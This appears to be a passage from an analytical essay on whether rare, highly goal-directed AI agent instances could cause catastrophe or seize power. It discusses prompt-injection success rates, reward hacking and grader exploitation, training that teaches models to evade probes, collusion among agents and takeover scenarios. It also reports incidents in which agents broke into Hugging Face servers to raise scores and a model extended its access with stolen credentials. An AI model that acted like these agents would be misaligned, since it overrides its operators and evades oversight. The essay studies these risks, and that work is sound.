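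If the instructions were the cause, they are the kind of lasting difference that the chance version requires. An operator can write them in an afternoon, whereas fine-tuning takes data and computing power. Instructions probably widen the spread among agents more than fine-tuning does, because so many more people write them. But they can only bring out what a model is already capable of, and an operator can delete them.

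Instructions can also reduce misbehavior. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that lines such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). In Anthropic's replays, an explicit prohibition from the operator likewise stopped Opus 4.7 from entering a real company's systems.

However, instructions can also come from an attacker, who hides them in material the agent will read, such as a web page. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, these attacks, called prompt injections, succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For the more vulnerable models, an operator's careful instructions put little limit on how extreme an agent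 can become, because an attacker can replace them.

### Does corrective training thin the tail?

Training can reduce bad behaviour as well as cause it. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, gave small models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that ordinary training, which rewarded success, taught the models to look at the answers almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe, a tiny model that detects a particular concept in a larger model's internal activity, so that training could penalise cheating even when the answer was right. The company says this sharply reduced the cheating. Its test models were only about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones.

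Comparisons between released models also suggest that training matters a great deal. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its cyber tests. AISI concluded that the details of training, including safety training, substantially affect this behaviour.

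The worst cases of cheating can become more dangerous even if the rate of cheating stays the same. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models exploit their graders in more sophisticated ways. For example, two models might each cheat in 10 per cent of runs, but one that attacks the computer hosting the test is more dangerous than one that looks up an answer.

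Averages over many situations have a similar problem. CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, places a tempting shortcut, such as somebody else's solution, in ten categories of task without expressly forbidding its use. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of certain game tasks but in 100 per cent of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports, so a single figure would not describe its behaviour on either kind of task.

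The best recent results are open to the same doubt. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited its evaluation in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 per cent. If all scenarios count equally, 0.8 per cent could mean a slight risk in every scenario, or a 20 per cent risk in one and none in the other 24. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the rest would score 4 per cent, close to the figure for the two Claude models. Training that left one such scenario uncorrected would have greatly lowered the average without improving the worst case.

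The opening table shows how a tester could be misled even within one kind of situation. In its last row, training lowers the mean by one standard deviation and widens the spread by 25 per cent. A tester who counted instances more than two of the original standard deviations above the original mean would see their share fall from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent and conclude that the training had worked. The improvement shrinks at higher thresholds and disappears at four standard deviations, a level that only about one instance in 32,000 exceeds. Training makes instances beyond that point more common, but a test of a few thousand instances would almost certainly not reveal the increase.

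Højmark and colleagues note that an honest model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching, so penalising misbehaviour may change only what the model believes graders reward. Most instances would then behave better, because they usually expect someone to check, but the few that were sure nobody would check could behave as badly as before. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

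None of this shows that corrective training usually leaves the tail unchanged. If training changes a model's goals, it could reduce extreme behaviour even in situations that no tester has thought of. Developers could test for this by keeping some good measures of misbehaviour out of training. Suppose that penalties based on one probe cut the cheating it detects by 90 per cent. If cheating that only a second, unused method detects also falls by about 90 per cent, the model has probably become less inclined to cheat. If that cheating stays level or rises, the model has probably learned to evade the first probe. *Fitness-Seekers* recommends such held-out measures, but adds that a developer in a race may be tempted to train against them too, and that each is useful only until that happens.

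Another approach is to assume that training will create some unwanted motive and try to choose a mild one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a drive to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the user describes. When training rewards cheating, it would strengthen this drive instead of something worse, much as a dam's spillway carries off floodwater that might otherwise break the dam. The aim is to produce fewer schemers, even if models seek scores more on average in this limited way. But a model motivated to meet the criteria it reads will also respond to criteria that an attacker writes. Hacker Opus refused to help with terrorism until a prompt told it that somebody was grading the answer.

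## Is one unusually goal-directed system enough to take power?

An AI system that tries to take power may fail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) puts the attempt and the success in separate premises. In the first, some AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and together cause more than about $1 trillion of damage. In the next, this power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is roughly 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, so the attempts could do that much damage and still fall far short of a takeover. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

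Even if one instance among millions is certain to try to take power, it still needs the ability and the access to succeed, and people and other AI systems will oppose it.

### The worst system, the total and the coalition

Harm from many AI systems can depend on the worst one, on their combined effects, or on whether enough of them act together. In the table, x is the harm a system contributes and T is the level at which harm becomes a catastrophe.

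| Harm depends on | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The worst system | largest x > T | One agent with the signing key for a popular software library publishes a malicious update |
| The total | sum of all x > T | Millions of purchasing agents each steer a little business toward their own developer |
| A coalition | at least k willing systems coordinate | The agents that run most of a country's power stations refuse to be switched off |

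The reply to the incoherence objection applies directly only to harms that depend on the worst system. A few extreme systems hardly affect harms that add up across all systems. Even under the Pareto distribution with α = 3, the largest of a million values typically makes up only about 0.01 per cent of their sum.

The total effect of many AI systems depends on the average system, which is the one the incoherence objection describes. Suppose each of a million agents pushes some outcome up or down by one unit at random. Most of the pushes cancel, and the net effect is typically about 1,000 units. If the agents share a slight bias, so that the average push is 0.01 units upward, the bias adds 10,000 units. Incoherence is therefore reassuring about the total effect only if the agents' errors cancel and they share no bias. Many errors don't cancel. For example, if two agents each delete a file by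 mistake, both files are lost.

Carlsmith describes a scenario in which each deployment may carry little risk, but the misbehaviour of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a disaster that no single system caused. He compares this to carbon emissions. People might still own the whole economy on paper while finding it harder and harder to get what they want from it. This worry does not depend on any one system being unusually goal-directed.

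Whether a coalition can form depends on how the willing instances are distributed among models. Suppose a takeover needs 100 instances of one model, and on average ten in a million would join. If each instance's willingness is independent of the others', a million instances will almost certainly include at least one that is willing, but the chance of at least 100 is practically zero. Suppose instead that 999 models in 1,000 have no willing instances and the remaining one has 10,000 in a million. The average is still ten in a million, but the chance that a given model has any willing instances falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that it has at least 100 rises to 0.1 per cent. Similarity between copies therefore makes a lone dangerous instance less likely and a large coalition more likely.

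One extreme system could still matter by starting a coalition. Suppose 100 systems differ in how many others must already be acting before they join. The first acts regardless, the second joins when it sees one other acting, the third joins when it sees two, and so on up to 99. The first system then sets off all the rest. But if the second system needed to see two others instead of one, the first would act alone. Two almost identical populations can therefore have opposite outcomes, and a test of the average system would not distinguish them.

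Carlsmith suggests how this could happen without any communication. A misaligned system might behave well long after its release because seeking power isn't worth the risk of being caught, then start seeking it once other systems have disrupted society enough to lower that risk. The attack on Hugging Face was similar in that most of the agents joined only after one had found a way in. Their readiness to join probably mattered more than the character of the agent that started the attack.

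### Persistence, capability and access

Persistence alone gives a system little power. It also needs the capability to carry out its plan and access to money, computers or equipment. Suppose that one instance in 1,000 is persistent enough, one in 1,000 is capable enough, and one in 1,000 has enough access. If these traits are independent, the share of instances with all of them is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

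Of a million instances, about 1,000 would be persistent enough, but the chance that any of them would also be capable enough and have enough access is only 0.1 per cent.

The traits are unlikely to be independent, because developers and customers have good reason to give their most persistent agents the most capable models and the widest permissions. The next table assumes that each trait follows a normal distribution and that any two traits of an instance have the correlation r. (This differs from ρ, which compares one instance with another.)

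| Correlation between traits (r) | Instances with all the traits, per million | Chance of at least one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 130 | practically 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes the dangerous combination more than 9,000 times as common. Even this moderate correlation has a large effect because extremes almost never occur together when they are independent.

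Carlsmith's argument also requires systems to have several traits at once. They must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He expects strong incentives to build systems with all of these traits, so he in effect expects a high correlation. But developers can also lower the correlation by limiting the access of systems they distrust. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model unusually good at finishing work without help, and the model lost nearly all the access that customers would have given it.

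The calculation could be too pessimistic, because one-in-a-thousand access may be far too little to take power. Carlsmith lists what else a system might need, including computing power, money, automated factories, human workers, political influence and secrecy. Several of these are hard to combine, since a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is difficult to hide. He also points out that a system can outperform any individual human without outperforming a large organisation that has good technology, including its own AI.

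On the other hand, an instance doesn't need every trait at the start. Seeking power involves gaining access, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face began without credentials and found some. A persistent and capable instance could therefore acquire the access it lacks. If one in ten such instances can do so, the requirement for access makes the dangerous combination ten times rarer rather than a thousand times rarer.

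### Would other systems hold it in check?

For much of history, a trained soldier with a sword and shield was only slightly more dangerous than a civilian, and a few civilians together could beat him. A modern soldier could defeat a great many people armed with swords, but he cannot take even a small city alone, because everybody else's weapons improved too. Extending the trend without accounting for those improvements suggests that a single soldier will eventually be able to conquer the world. Military coups come closest to one soldier taking power, and their leaders have to win over a significant part of the army. Many coups fail because the plotters cannot coordinate, or cannot trust people who have just broken their oaths.

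The conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 Spanish soldiers. The Inca had none of their weapons, and the Spanish had local allies and arrived just after a civil war. The conquest is therefore better evidence for what a small force can do when it has a large technical lead and can form a coalition than for the claim that being unusually goal-directed is enough to take power.

The capability an AI system needs for a takeover depends on how capable the rest of the world is. A system that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with better security and AI systems that work for its defenders. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly distinguishes *supercapabilities*, which are enormous by present standards, from *superpowers*, which are enormous compared with what everybody else has. Under the definition he takes from the philosopher Nick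 Bostrom, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. At most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, and possibly none will.

Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services that perform limited tasks, including developing new services. He calls this *comprehensive AI services*. No single system would then hold most of the world's AI capability, and people could use some systems to check others. He imagines a world that prepares by first using AI systems to search for possible attacks in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. Defenders then build whatever the simulations show they need, with plenty to spare, and keep watch for dangerous physical capabilities. In such a world, a superintelligent agent with bad goals would not necessarily be able to take over. The argument depends on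 the defenders preparing before the agent appears, and Drexler admits that his sketch raises more questions than he can explore in it.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put more trust in institutions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that they don't accept that a more capable model automatically has more power, and that they think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises them as arguing that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

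If they are right, a highly goal-directed system would usually lack access because nobody would have a reason to grant it. But organisations don't always decide what access a system gets. In Anthropic's incidents, the models got internet access by mistake, and Mythos 5 extended its access with stolen credentials. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it (giving it goals they would endorse).

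The two hopeful accounts also conflict. Drexler's prepared world needs powerful security services and extensive surveillance, while Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. His concern also applies to the reply, because if one central system guards everything, capturing or corrupting it may be enough to take power. A harm that used to require a coalition would then depend on the worst system.

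### Checks that fail together

Rival AI systems can keep one system from taking power only if they don't collude with it. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of these conditions favoured collusion.

| Condition | Drexler's view | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | More systems make collusion harder | About 700 took part |
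| Effect of a defector | Collusion is harder if one defector can ruin it | An agent could have alerted a person, but apparently none tried |
| Similarity | Similar systems collude more easily | About 95 per cent of attackers ran the same model |
| Visibility | Collusion is easier if systems repeatedly see each other's actions | The agents shared a message board |

Having many agents should have protected Hugging Face, but it didn't because the attack could succeed without all of them cooperating. Drexler's proposal avoids most of these conditions. He would have different kinds of systems propose and criticise answers, give each one only the information it needs, and keep it from remembering earlier problems. That seems workable for systems that answer questions, but it is harder for agents that work for days on a shared project, because they need memory and access to each other's work.

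Systems may also collude without an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which programs that repeatedly set prices against each other ended up doing this, charging more than competition would allow. A shared interest in higher prices is much simpler than a shared plan for taking power, but this research shows that finding no secret messages between systems doesn't rule out collusion.

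*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws remedies from the ways governments break up cartels, including penalties, audits, market rules and leniency for members who confess. Leniency might work well on the reward-seeking copies that Mallen describes, since he expects one to report another for a reward. It would probably fail with copies that share a goal and don't care which of them achieves it. The paper also lists open problems, including hidden messages and agents that adapt faster than the institutions governing them.

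An AI system can act much faster than people can review its actions. If each of the 1,881 actions in the long Mythos 5 run had taken ten seconds, the run would have lasted a little over five hours. A person who reviews suspicious transcripts once a day would often not see such a run until after it had ended. An automated monitor can respond in seconds, but it may have the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

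Institutions are slower still. Carlsmith expects that people would notice early failures and respond with recalls, laws or even international bans, which he thinks could well prevent a catastrophe. He cites nuclear power and human cloning as useful technologies that people have limited. But he also notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem is still getting worse. More capable systems might also fail less often in ways that people notice, because they can predict which attempts will get them caught, so the warnings could stop while the danger remains.

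Checks are weakest where attack is easier than defence. Suppose 1,000 water companies each have a 99.9 per cent chance of repelling an attacker. An attacker that tries all of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, but practically no chance of getting into half. One extreme system could therefore do serious damage without coming close to controlling the water supply. This changes if the companies all use software with the same flaw, because the attacks would then succeed or fail together.

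Drexler points out that some operating systems come with mathematical proofs of their security, which would rule out certain attacks. But a proof about software doesn't protect a password that somebody has left in a file.

An attacker that seizes power must also defend it, so an advantage for attackers makes destruction easier without making a stable takeover equally easy. The exception is destruction so severe that nobody can fight back, or a credible threat of it. Carlsmith suggests that an AI system might be well placed to make such a threat, because a biological weapon wouldn't harm it, it could keep backup copies, and it might have no known location to retaliate against. But people also have an advantage, because the world's infrastructure is built for human use, and a system that killed the people who run that infrastructure might soon lose its power supply.

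### Would a persistent system want power?

All this assumes that a highly goal-directed system would seek power. The usual reason to think so is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as money and survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a leading statement of it, by Bostrom, combines two claims that need separate support:

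- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.

An argument for AI takeover needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**.

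Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit establish only a weaker claim. Far more people want to be paid than want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One of these arguments starts from misalignment. Training is imperfect, so AI systems will probably have goals that people didn't intend. Thorstad accepts this but notes that a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned. A takeover requires a system that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or that values something else enough to outweigh that concern. He doubts that training errors this extreme are likely in systems that understand human morality as well as language models do. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being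 a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused his suggestion to give everybody tumours to speed up the research.

That is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system can understand a limit without respecting it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Still, breaking into a company to improve a test score is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad objects that nobody has shown how one leads to the other.

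The other argument is mathematical. Thorstad examines a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021, which define the power of a situation by how well an agent in it could do on average, given all the goals it might have:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total reward − reward now)

Later rewards count less toward the total, with γ as the discount factor. An agent with more options has more power in this sense. For example, each possible situation might have a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one situation forever, so its power is the average reward, 0.5. An agent that can choose between two situations and stay in the better one has a power of 0.67, and one that can choose among ten has a power of 0.91.

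Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different situations, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent only one option, so most assignments favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad replies that keeping options open is not the same as disempowering people. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from options, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on counting states. Suppose an agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has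 9,900 states and the rest of the world has 100, the best state will be in Dreamland for 99 per cent of assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will want.

His remaining objection is that training does not assign rewards at random. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make harm likely. The theorems likewise give little basis for predicting a trained system's goals without knowing how training shaped it.

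These objections weaken the selection version more than the chance version. The selection version depends on power-seeking following from the goal-directedness that customers pay for, which is close to the general claim that Thorstad says nobody has established. The chance version doesn't require a wide range of agents to pursue power catastrophically, since one or a few could be enough. But without instrumental convergence, its supporters lose their easiest reason for thinking that such agents exist, and they have to explain why unplanned variation would produce a system that seeks power rather than one that just works unusually hard.

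The desire for power is then one more trait that has to coincide with the others. With a correlation of 0.5, about nine instances in a million are persistent, capable and well-placed enough, so the chance that a million instances include at least one is over 99.9 per cent. If one in 100 of those would also pursue power to a catastrophic degree, the chance that a million instances include one with all four traits is about 9 per cent.

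Drexler gives a reason to think many persistent systems would lack this desire. Instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, but most practical tasks are limited in both. A translation system has no use for more computers once it has translated the sentence. Acquiring them would waste resources, and training can penalise that waste. But some tasks only sound limited. Drexler notes that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery, because there is always a slightly better game.

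The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a limited goal, and they still took control of servers when they thought this would help their scores. A limited goal doesn't prevent an agent from seeking power, but it gives the agent little reason to keep that power after the task is over. Such an agent is unlikely to take over, but it could still cause a disaster whose risk depends on the worst system. If it had enough access, it could shut down a hospital's computers or destroy the only copy of a database while working on a task, because neither harm requires it to keep power afterwards.
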